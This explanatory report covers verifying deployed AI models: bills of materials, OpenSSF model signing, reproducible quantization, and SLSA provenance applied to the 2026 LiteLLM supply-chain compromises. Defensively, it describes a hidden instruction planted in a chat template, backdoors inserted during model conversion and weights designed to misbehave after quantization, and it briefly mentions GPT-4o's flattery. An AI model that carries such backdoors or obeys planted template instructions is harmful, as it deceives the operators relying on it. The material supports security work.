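| Test scores | "performanceMetrics" | "ai_metric" |

Example Health could therefore express its record in either format, but it could also produce a valid file that contains much less. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version at the top level of a CycloneDX file, and even the record's serial number is optional.

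SPDX has few mandatory AI fields by design. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and settled on 20 for models, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. (The paper gives the total as 36, but these figures add up to 38.) The contributors wanted companies to adopt the format, so they required only information that most real projects would already have and left more ambitious fields for later releases.

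The model's digest is easy to forget, and two published examples omit it. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes an imaginary text-to-speech model, including its ancestor, training data, limitations and error rate of 3.2 per cent. A shorter example from the SPDX AI Working Group describes a program that classifies the mood of a text, including the energy each use consumes and an accuracy score to seven decimal places. These are teaching examples, and both formats have room for a digest, but a company that copied either example as a template would produce a record its customers couldn't match to a file.

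Some other changes to a model have no obvious place in a bill of materials. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of security evidence for language models and found that, as of October 2025, neither format had dedicated fields for quantization, for adapters (small add-on files that modify a model's weights) or for checking that a tokenizer is intact. CycloneDX is now at version 1.7. Its optional AI properties include one that marks a component as a tokenizer, so an author can at least list the tokenizer separately and give its digest.

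### What the general rules of July 2026 add

The G7 elements supplement the general minimum elements for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 international partner agencies and published on 29 July, is the first update to that general list since 2021. Its 17 data fields apply to all software, including AI, but none is specific to AI. It refers readers to the G7 guidance for AI-specific fields.

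The component digest is new in the 2026 list. It fills a gap in the G7 guidance, whose infrastructure element lists software without digests. An author who follows both documents would give the hospital digests for the serving engine and each library, as well as the model.

However, CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, even configuration files that matter for security. Model weights are numbers and a system prompt is text, so the supplier of a chatbot could arguably omit both and still meet the general list. The G7 guidance closes this gap for the weights.

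The two documents also differ on points that matter for a fine-tuned model. CISA asks for exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 group allows several. Under CISA's July definition, a component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. The G7 definition also covers software "largely derived from" something else. Example Health's finished weights run without Base-8B, so Base-8B would not be a dependency under CISA's definition. If Example Health had supplied only an adapter, which needs the original weights to run, Base-8B would be one. An operator who relies on CISA's general list alone might therefore learn about the base model when given an adapter but not when given finished weights, although both are fine-tuned versions of the same model.

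### Hosted models

The specimen is a favourable case because the hospital has the files. Under the G7 guidance, an author without access to the model file should mark the hash value as unknown. Most organisations that buy a hosted model lack this access. With a hosted model, the hospital could fill in dozens of fields in the bill of materials for its patient-advice system, but it would have to write "unknown" for the hash that identifies the model.

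The provider has the file and could publish its digest, but the hospital couldn't recompute the digest and would have to trust the provider. The digest would still have some value. By publishing a new one with each update, the provider would let customers know when to test again. If it lied, it would be making a specific false statement that an investigator with access to its servers could expose.

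CISA asks authors to say whether a missing entry is unknown to them or withheld. The hash entry in the G7 guidance mentions only "unknown". The distinction would help a buyer, because a provider that writes "withheld" admits that it has the hash, and the buyer can ask for it as a condition of the contract.

CISA wants a new SBOM for every version or update, but concedes that hosted software changes so often that this may overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that suppliers could offer snapshots through an API instead. A snapshot would show when a provider had replaced a model, but it probably wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, since the listed models and software could have stayed the same while requests went to the wrong servers.

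### Prompts, settings and test results

A bill of materials could still help people compare the deployed system with the tested one if it covered the whole configuration. The 50 G7 elements cover some parts of the configuration well and others hardly at all.

The G7 bill of materials includes a digest of the weights, a list of the serving software, and a link to a separate hardware inventory if one exists. Tools and external services go under system components and data flows. The tokenizer appears only as an example of input processing, where an author might name its type. Filters appear as an example of a security control, so an author can write that the system has an output filter without identifying its version or rules.

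No element covers the system prompt or the sampling settings. The guidance mentions "hyper-parameters" as something an author might list under model properties, but the word usually refers to training. SPDX's *hyperparameter* entry defines them as settings that developers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate. Sampling settings, such as temperature, apply only when the model runs. An author could record sampling settings in a free-text field, but a reader couldn't count on finding them there.

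If OpenAI had kept a G7 record for ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the record would have shown a new hash value and timestamp for the model. When OpenAI then edited the system prompt to limit the new model's flattery, the model's entries would have stayed the same. At most, the system's version and timestamp would have changed, and a customer couldn't have told from them what OpenAI had edited.

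Evaluation results are also loosely specified. The *security metrics* element holds benchmark scores, such as how well the model resists manipulation. Authors aren't asked to record who ran the test, when, with which prompt or on which digest. They can also link to a system card or describe a dataset used for evaluation, but no element ties an evaluation report to the exact configuration the evaluator tested. Example Health could therefore list Base-8B's refusal score next to the digest of its own fine-tuned weights and still follow the guidance.

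An evaluator could use existing formats to link a test result more tightly to the system tested. CycloneDX can treat a configuration as a component. According to Ecma International, version 1.7 can also record claims, signed statements and supporting evidence. The evaluator could list the weights, prompt, filter and launch settings as components, give a digest for each, and attach the test result to that set. The hospital could then ask its supplier for a list in the same form and compare the two. The evaluator, supplier and hospital would have to agree to do this, because none of the minimum lists requires it.

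The omissions make sense because the guidance is meant to help organisations track vulnerabilities and reduce cybersecurity risks, and for that purpose it matters more which libraries a system contains than what its prompt says. The guidance also warns that the inventory "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. A hospital that did so would learn about known flaws in its system's components, but it still wouldn't know whether it was running the system that was tested.

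### How complete the records are in practice

Few companies publish such records yet. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the slow uptake to limited awareness, immature tools, and competing formats that are sometimes incompatible.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) addresses the quality of bills of materials only indirectly, because it examines records generated by a tool instead of ones written by developers. The study ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The tool builds a CycloneDX record from each model's public page and scores the record's completeness out of 100.

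The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no record scored above 68.7. These scores make the records look somewhat better than they are, since 20 of the points come from fields that the tool fills in itself, such as the format name and serial number. The fields about the model were much less complete.

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
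| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Test metrics | 0% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A company that checks only whether the field is filled in would have passed almost all the records.

The zero for test metrics may partly reflect the tool, which probably fails to extract some information that publishers provided. Model pages on Hugging Face often report benchmark scores, and six other fields, including intended use, were also empty in all 97,940 records. Erfan and colleagues find that records were generally fuller for models whose pages named a licence, a dataset or a paper. The study measures the repository and the tool together, so a developer who wrote a record by hand might do better.

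An operator would most want to know how many of the records could identify a file and whether their entries are true. The study shows neither, because the fields it counts don't include a digest and it measures only whether an entry is present. No published study appears to check a large number of AI bills of materials against the models they describe, and CISA places accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its general list.

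Erfan and colleagues report that many of the 269 records with the highest score describe redistributed or quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. An operator who chose a model for its complete documentation could easily end up with weights that differ from the ones the original developer tested.

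## Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue: the OpenSSF standard

A digest in a bill of materials is useful only if the operator has reason to believe that it came from the model's publisher, and a digital signature can provide that reason. Since March 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue of AI software. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures.

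NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue using the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format with NVIDIA, Google, the security company HiddenLayer and others. Anyone who downloads a signed model can check its signature with a free tool.

### From publication to loading

The publisher starts with a folder that holds the finished model, usually several weight files, configuration files and a tokenizer. The signing tool computes a digest of each file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest. It can also hash a very large file in sections so that several processors share the work.

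With one signature over the whole manifest, new weights paired with an old tokenizer fail the check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if publishers signed each file separately, people could mix signed files from different releases and every signature would still be valid.

Next, the tool puts the manifest into a statement in in-toto, an open format for signed statements about software. Each statement has a list of subjects, which here are the paths and digests, and a section for the signer's claims about them. The tool signs the statement without changing the model's own files. It saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check the signature in a small separate file, normally called model.sig.

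A recipient such as the hospital then has four things to do:

1. It checks the signature on the statement, which shows that nobody has changed the list of digests since the signer signed it.
2. It decides whether it trusts that signer for this model.
3. It recomputes the digest of every file on its own disk.
4. It compares the results with the signed list and rejects the model if anything differs.

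The hospital would download the model, its signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC, then run one command. If everything matches, the tool prints "Verification succeeded." It is easy to overlook checking that the certificate is really NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA's instructions say to download it from NGC too. An attacker who controlled the site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the command would still succeed for a first-time visitor. A hospital that had kept the certificate from an earlier visit, or got it from another source, would notice the replacement.

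The signer may not be the developer. One of NVIDIA's example signed models is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. To check whether they match the files Meta released, the hospital would need a signature or a list of digests from Meta.

The hospital still needs the evaluator's digests to check whether its files are the ones that were safety-tested. The evaluator could publish its own manifest or a single digest for the whole folder. Red Hat's preview build of the tool can compute that single digest.

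### One file altered and another added

In an invented example, a publisher signs a model with three files: the weights, the tokenizer and a chat template. The chat template is a text file that arranges a user's message in the layout the model expects. Before a hospital downloads the files, somebody inserts a hidden instruction into the chat template and adds a fourth file containing program code.

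| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest the hospital computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors (weights) | 5ad3e018 | 5ad3e018 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | c47b92f6 | c47b92f6 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 08e1d7a3 | b25f6c90 | Altered |
| loader.py | Not listed | 91ca3e4d | Added |

The signature is still valid because the attacker did not change model.sig, but the check fails when the tool compares the two lists. If the attacker had also edited the digests in model.sig to match the new files, the signature would have been invalid. The attacker could pass both checks by signing a new manifest with a different key, but the signer would then not be the publisher. The recipient therefore tells the tool whose signature to expect.

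A missing file also makes the check fail. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch" without naming the file.

A program that checked only the three files on the signed list would find the altered template but miss the added file, loader.py, which could be dangerous if the hospital's software runs code it finds beside the weights. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they run the check, though it excludes Git's bookkeeping files. Any change among the excluded files would go unnoticed, so the list of exclusions should be short.

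A signature covering only the weights would not have revealed either change. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata in this way, and reports that publishers commonly sign only some of their files. The attack cannot work if the publisher signs the complete bundle and the recipient checks all of it when the model is used.

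An OMS signature over a full folder therefore covers more than the weights digest in a G7 bill of materials does, because it includes any chat template or default sampling settings stored in the folder. It doesn't cover a system prompt that the hospital writes later, a filter that runs as a separate service, or the serving software.

### Three ways to hold the key

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. The format is always the same, but what the recipient has to know in advance depends on the signing method.

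| Method | What the recipient must know | What the signer must protect | Entry in a public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider | The login account | Yes, with the public service |
| Certificate | The authority that issued it, or the signer's own certificate | A long-lived private key | No |
| Bare key pair | The signer's public key | A long-lived private key | No |

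With a bare key pair, the signature file doesn't identify the key's owner, so the recipient must get the public key from a source it trusts. A certificate adds a name, which the recipient can rely on if a certificate authority has checked it. Signers can also issue their own certificates, but anyone can put any name on a self-signed certificate, so the recipient again has to trust the source of the file.

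Sigstore, the project that runs a transparency log for software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every model, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider returns a token, a short-lived signed message that identifies the account. An automated training job can obtain a token of its own.
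2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a signing key to that account. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest, then records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log.
4. The log returns a proof of inclusion, which the tool stores in model.sig.

A recipient can check the signature years later, even though the certificate expired soon after signing. The log entry has a timestamp, so the recipient can confirm that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

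Suppose an employee of Base Lab (the fictional developer of Base-8B) uses the company's release account to sign an altered model. The signature will pass recipients' checks only if it has a log entry showing Base Lab's identity. If Base Lab monitors the log for its own name, it will find a signing event that matches none of its releases and can warn its customers. Without the log, the company might learn of the false release only when somebody complained.

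The log doesn't stop a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's signature, and people discover such a release only if they check the log. Sigstore's announcement overstates the protection when it claims that, with monitoring, an insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". The documentation in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and notes that an automatic monitor is still in development.

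Google similarly overstates what the public log does when it argues that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different things, so that "any user would get the exact same model". A publisher could sign two different models, register both, and send one to the evaluator and the other to the hospital. The hospital's check would still succeed, although somebody comparing the two public entries could catch the publisher.

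### Who signs models now

NVIDIA's catalogue is the clearest case of large-scale use. The tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the formal standard on 25 June. Version 1.1.1 of the tool followed on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026, according to CERN's copy of the package index. Google called version 1.0 stable, but the package's listing still classes the tool as alpha software.

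Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models as people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle as a hub that has integrated OMS, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype, which suggests that Kaggle had not yet introduced it for everyone. In the prototype, the site signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This would help users check whether a model came from Meta's account or an impostor's, but not whether anyone changed it before the upload. IBM also labels its signing of the Granite models experimental.

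Hugging Face has an older, narrower mechanism for signing changes to a repository. Git lets anyone submit a change under another person's name. *Signing commits with GPG*, from Hugging Face's documentation, explains that users can optionally sign their changes with a personal key and upload the public half to their account, and the site then marks those changes as verified. This identifies who made a change, but it doesn't produce an OMS signature file that is distributed with the model.

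The OMS announcements don't name any frontier laboratory that signs its own released weights. People at Google, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the standard, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the technical steering committee of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that promotes signing. Their involvement isn't evidence that their companies sign released models, though some may sign weights internally without announcing it. Customers of closed models never receive the files, so a public signature would be of little direct use to them.

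Signing has spread faster than signature checking. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that publishers are adopting signing but that operators still have to set up checks by hand when they download a model to serve it.

### A claim with a name attached

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how an operator should treat a signature. Under its "claimant model", every signed statement is a claim by an identified party. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a model has a certain digest, claims about how it was made, and claims that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

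A signed test score would pass signature verification even if it were invented. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for people to stop trusting the signer.

This seems a sound way to think about signatures, since nobody has to decide centrally who is honest. But someone has to discover the false claim, and the hospital may already have relied on it by then. CoSAI also sometimes makes stronger claims. It writes that once a signature is valid, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation", but they can believe it only as far as they trust the signer. It also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, which is true only for recipients who check the signature and know whose it should be.

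OMS doesn't yet carry most of these claims. The in-toto statement has room for a model card or a test result, but Maruseac and colleagues list this as future work, and the documentation for version 1.1.1 still describes it as an idea. An evaluator who wants to sign a test result today has to issue a separate statement that includes the model's digest. NVIDIA's signatures correspond to the lowest of CoSAI's three maturity levels, which links a model's content to an identity. The second level links a model's signature to those of the models it derives from, and the third adds detailed development records that an operator's software can check automatically.

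### Compromise before signing, and stolen keys

SolarWinds, a US company, sold software for managing corporate networks. In 2020 its customers discovered that attackers had put a backdoor into its updates. HiddenLayer notes that the altered files went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid digital certificate. The malicious update therefore passed as genuine when customers checked its signature.

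CoSAI cites the same attack as an example of a leaked signing key. HiddenLayer's account fits the known facts better, since the attackers changed the software while SolarWinds was building it and the company then signed the result. Short-lived keys protect against a leak but would not have stopped SolarWinds from signing the compromised build.

HiddenLayer replies that operators should scan models as well as checking their signatures. A scanner looks for malicious code in the files, and the signature then shows that the scanned model is the one in use. This is reasonable advice, although HiddenLayer sells a scanner. Scanning is less helpful against harmful behaviour trained into the weights, which Google calls an "uninspectable collection".

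The other reply is to sign earlier. CoSAI wants publishers to sign at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model between the two. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would still verify if someone had altered the model earlier. Even a signature made during training wouldn't help if attackers controlled the training machines, and Google assumes they don't in its case for signing. A record of how a model or program was built, such as one in the SLSA format, documents some of what happened before signing.

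Anyone who steals a private key can sign in its owner's name. Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's login account, or the automated job that signs releases, can still obtain a certificate. The attack would leave an entry in the public log. For publishers who prefer to keep a key, the tool supports hardware devices that store the key and sign without releasing it.

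NVIDIA's customers check a model's signature against NVIDIA's own certificate instead of a Sigstore login, and this method doesn't require an entry in Sigstore's log. Someone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could therefore produce signatures that customers would accept and that nobody watching the log would see.

### Converted and quantized copies

A model's signature fails verification if any signed file changes, even for a legitimate reason such as format conversion. CoSAI therefore recommends that whoever fine-tunes, converts or quantizes a model sign the new version and pass on the earlier claims, so that a chain of signatures leads back to the original. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this takes work at every step, because each transformation requires new digests and a new signature, and some models exceed a terabyte.

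A larger problem is that the new signature doesn't show that the signer converted the model honestly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the signer could add a backdoor during conversion and the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai investigated how often outsiders could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in August 2026 that offer models in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models on personal computers. Two had no weight file, leaving 198. The inputs to the conversion were available for 148 of these. The inputs are the full-precision weights and, where the converter had used them, calibration data, which are statistics that help decide how to round each weight. None of the 198 recorded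 the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, so by the study's standard outsiders could verify none of them from the published record.

The result reflects what converters write down, and GGUF has no field for the build environment. The files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type. They then supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five on Arm processors.

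One missing detail was the precision of each part of the model, which mattered for models that combine different kinds of layer. The other was a compiler setting. A compiler can merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds the result once instead of twice. This occasionally changes the scale the converter chooses for a block of weights, and so the stored file. Liu and Tsai found a setting that gave identical files on every platform they tried. It made the model only 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text, but it isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for these conversions.

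If converters adopted that setting, published their calibration data and signed a list of all their inputs, an operator could verify many quantized copies by repeating the conversion. Liu and Tsai's trial, however, failed to reproduce a file from an older release. Even with better records, this method would not detect full-precision weights that an attacker has designed to behave well until somebody quantizes them. An honest conversion of those weights would produce the harmful file, and anyone who repeated it would get the same file.

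### Between the check and the loading

If the hospital verifies a model on Monday and loads it on Friday from a disk that several programs can write to, the Monday check won't detect changes made in between. CoSAI therefore recommends checking again immediately before loading the model into memory, and OpenSSF advises checking each time anyone uses the model.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that automates the signature check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The add-on runs the check before a program starts and stops it from starting if the check fails. It checks only programs that the operator has labelled, and labelling an existing program has no effect until someone recreates it. Sigstore described the add-on as an early proof of concept.

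Repeated checks take time because the machine has to read every byte. Downloading a 140-gigabyte model took 40.7 minutes in Kliukovkin's tests. He found that a separate pass to compute digests after a download could add up to 53 per cent to the delivery time, but computing them as the data arrived added less than 0.1 per cent. He has proposed building this method into KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. In his design, a download that doesn't match the expected digest would never reach the model server. The proposal was still under review when he published the results.

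The verified files sit on storage that other programs in the same group can reach, and a malicious program or an administrator could still alter them after the check. If the model server alone crashes and restarts, it rereads the files without a new check. Kliukovkin reduces the risk by giving the server read-only access to the files, but he assumes that the machine and the programs beside the server are trustworthy. An operator who can't assume that needs hardware evidence of what the machine has loaded.

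## The LiteLLM compromises: what a record of the build can show

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests between an organisation's applications and the companies that supply its AI models. In March and again in October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM under its own name. They used a different route each time, which makes the two releases a good test of build provenance, a signed record of how software was built.

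An evaluator should record the gateway, because it can change both a request and its destination. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* explains that many teams install LiteLLM so that traffic can move to another provider when one goes down. A different model may then answer. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM also altered requests that the programming tool Claude Code sent through Amazon's Bedrock service, moving system instructions to a different field. According to LiteLLM, the answers stayed correct, but the change stopped the provider from reusing text it had already processed, and affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. An operator who compared only the weights, prompt and filter would have missed the change.

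### March: packages from outside the pipeline

Python programmers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The project's automated release pipeline builds each package and publishes it there. On 24 March somebody skipped the pipeline and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

The project believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran inside the pipeline. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a maintainer's PyPI credentials. Those credentials let them publish to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. The project found no malicious code in its main branch on GitHub, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that neither compromised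 version had a matching release there.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them, while Snyk says about three hours. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says the team and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. LiteLLM uses 16:00 when it tells users whether they might have installed one, and operators searching their installation records should do the same.

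The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines it reached. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Customers who ran the project's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, were not affected because LiteLLM had pinned each dependency in it to a specific version.

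LiteLLM stopped releasing for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its pipeline. LiteLLM's notes for the next release, *v1.83.0*, mention isolated environments and short-lived credentials. The project also began signing its Docker images. By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases ran through a private repository, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish them.

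The team also compared the contents of 20 earlier PyPI packages and 20 Docker images with the source code and found them all clean. Its published list shows that a version number doesn't always identify a single commit, even when there is no attack. The PyPI package and the Docker image for version 1.81.15 came from different commits.

### October: a bad release from the official pipeline

At first LiteLLM suspected that the October attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw. Two days after the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gave a different explanation. On 27 May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a GitHub access token that belonged to the owner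 of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker later obtained two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline build from a different repository. That change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

Publishing normally required an engineer to start the release and the office account to approve it, but earlier that week the team had allowed any two engineers to do this so that it could ship bug fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. One person who controls two accounts can therefore satisfy a rule meant to require two people. Jensen and Wang point out that even if the office account's approval had still been required, the owner's token would have been enough to remove that requirement.

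The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October and in the Docker registries from 11:46 to 14:20. The Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to it, so an operator could get the malware without asking for that version. The team noticed shortly before 13:00 but took longer to remove the Docker images because it had to wake the people with access.

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI providers' keys among the malware's targets. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

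LiteLLM locked its registries, removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and by mid-November had switched to short-lived signing certificates. These certificates would probably not have stopped this release, because LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, and the same pipeline could have requested a certificate for it.

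### What SLSA provenance contains

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification for build records. A SLSA provenance record is a signed statement in the in-toto format, which OMS also uses for model signatures. It has four main parts:

- the output, with the digest of each file the build produced
- the builder, meaning the service that ran the build
- the instructions and settings that people outside the build service supplied, usually including the source repository and revision
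- the inputs the builder fetched, such as libraries and tools, with their digests where known

How much a user can rely on the record depends on who made it and who could have altered it. Version 1.2 of SLSA has four build levels.

| Level | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A build record exists | Helps people catch honest mistakes; easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
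| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the project's build steps | Makes the record much harder to falsify during the build |

An operator who downloads a package checks its record in three steps:

1. It checks the signature and confirms that the signer is a build service it trusts, and for which level.
2. It computes the package's digest and compares it with the output digest in the record.
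3. It compares the builder, source repository and build settings with the ones it expects for this project.

The operator can also do the same for the libraries that went into the package. The third step takes the most preparation because the operator needs the expected values beforehand, which it could take from the project's documentation or earlier releases.

### Applying the check to both releases

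Suppose LiteLLM had published SLSA provenance for every release and an operator had refused any package without it. The table also includes a comparison with the official source code, which is separate from provenance but similar to what LiteLLM did in its audit.

| Check | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March) | Version 1.107.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record from the official pipeline | Fails: none could exist | Passes |
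| Digest in the record matches the package | Nothing to compare | Passes |
| Source repository is the official one | Nothing to compare | Fails, if the record includes the repository the code came from |
| Contents match the official source for that version | Fails: no such release | Fails: the official source was clean |

The March packages would have failed at the first step. The attackers could have made their own record, but it would have had the wrong signer. The check works only if the operator requires a record. Software that checks provenance only when it is present would have installed both versions.

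In October the expected system built the bad release, so a check of the signature, builder and digest would have passed. But the container image's build records listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, according to Help Net Security, when the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. A program comparing the two names would have rejected the release, even though a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

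That finding concerns the container image, and a record for the Python package might not have included the false name, depending on how the pipeline fetched its code. LiteLLM ran releases from one repository and kept the program's source in another. Some build services record only the repository that contains the release instructions, which here would have been the genuine private one. If those instructions fetched code from elsewhere, the code's address might appear among the inputs, but SLSA doesn't guarantee a complete list even at level 3. A project that separates its release instructions from its code should therefore make the code's address an explicit setting, so that it has to appear in the record.

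Level 3 wouldn't have prevented the October release, but it would have made it difficult for the attacker to hide that the build used a false source. At level 1, anyone who controls the build steps can write whatever they like in the record, including the correct repository name. At level 3, the build service writes the record and the project can't alter it.

Provenance would have been much less help if the attacker had put the malware in the genuine repository, which the owner's token might well have allowed. The builder, source and digest would still have been correct. The same would have been true in March if the compromised scanner had altered the package during an official build, as happened to SolarWinds' software. An investigator might later have found the scanner's version among the build's inputs, but the operator's check would have passed.

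An operator who already has an evaluated version can avoid much of this by installing it by digest instead of by a label such as "latest". Anyone who had done so with a clean LiteLLM image would have kept running that image through both attacks. But gateways need security fixes, and the digest of an old version cannot confirm a new one. Provenance is most useful when the operator is deciding whether to accept an update and evaluate it.

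### Builds that other people can repeat

With provenance, the operator still has to trust the build service. A reproducible build removes most of the need for that trust. The project publishes its source code, build instructions and a description of the build environment, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit. Several independent groups can then build the program and compare digests. To go undetected, an attacker would have to compromise all of them, or something they share, such as the compiler.

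An independent rebuild would have exposed the October release without anyone reading a build record. The official source for version 1.107.0 was clean, so a group that built it would have got a different file from the one on PyPI. In March the group would have found no official release to build, which should also have raised an alarm.

Ordinary software often fails to meet this standard for mundane reasons, such as a build inserting the current time into a file or storing a folder's contents in whatever order the disk returns them. LiteLLM's audit list includes two Docker images for version 1.82.3, one of them marked stable, that came from the same commit but have different digests. The difference may be harmless, but nobody can tell from the digests. Programmers can fix these problems by setting timestamps to a constant and sorting the files. Volunteers have made most of the packages in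 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, reproducible.

### A provenance record for training

Training a model also turns inputs into an output file, so a training record can have the same structure as a software build record.

| Part of the record | A gateway release | A fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Release pipeline | Training platform |
| Code | Commit of the program | Commit of the training program |
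| Inputs | Libraries and build tools | Base weights, tokenizer and dataset |
| Environment | Operating system and compiler | Machine-learning framework, drivers and type of chip |
| Settings | Version and target processor | Learning rate, number of steps, random seed |
| Output | Digest of the package | Digest of each weight file |

The hospital had only Example Health's word for which base model and dataset were used to make the fine-tuned model. If an independent training platform had computed the digests of the base weights and dataset as it loaded them, then signed them together with the digest of the resulting model, the hospital could rely on the platform instead of Example Health.

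A frontier model would need a chain of such records, since its developer trains it in several stages and each stage starts from the weights of the one before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers during training and learns from their scores, so part of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. The platform would have to record that data as the model generated it, along with the digest of whatever program or model gave the scores.

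Outsiders usually can't confirm the record by repeating the training run. An exact repetition needs about as much computing as the original, and rounding can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but thousands of them working together may add numbers in an order that depends on which finishes first. Each small difference changes the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the changed weights, so two runs with the same code, data and settings can end with different files.

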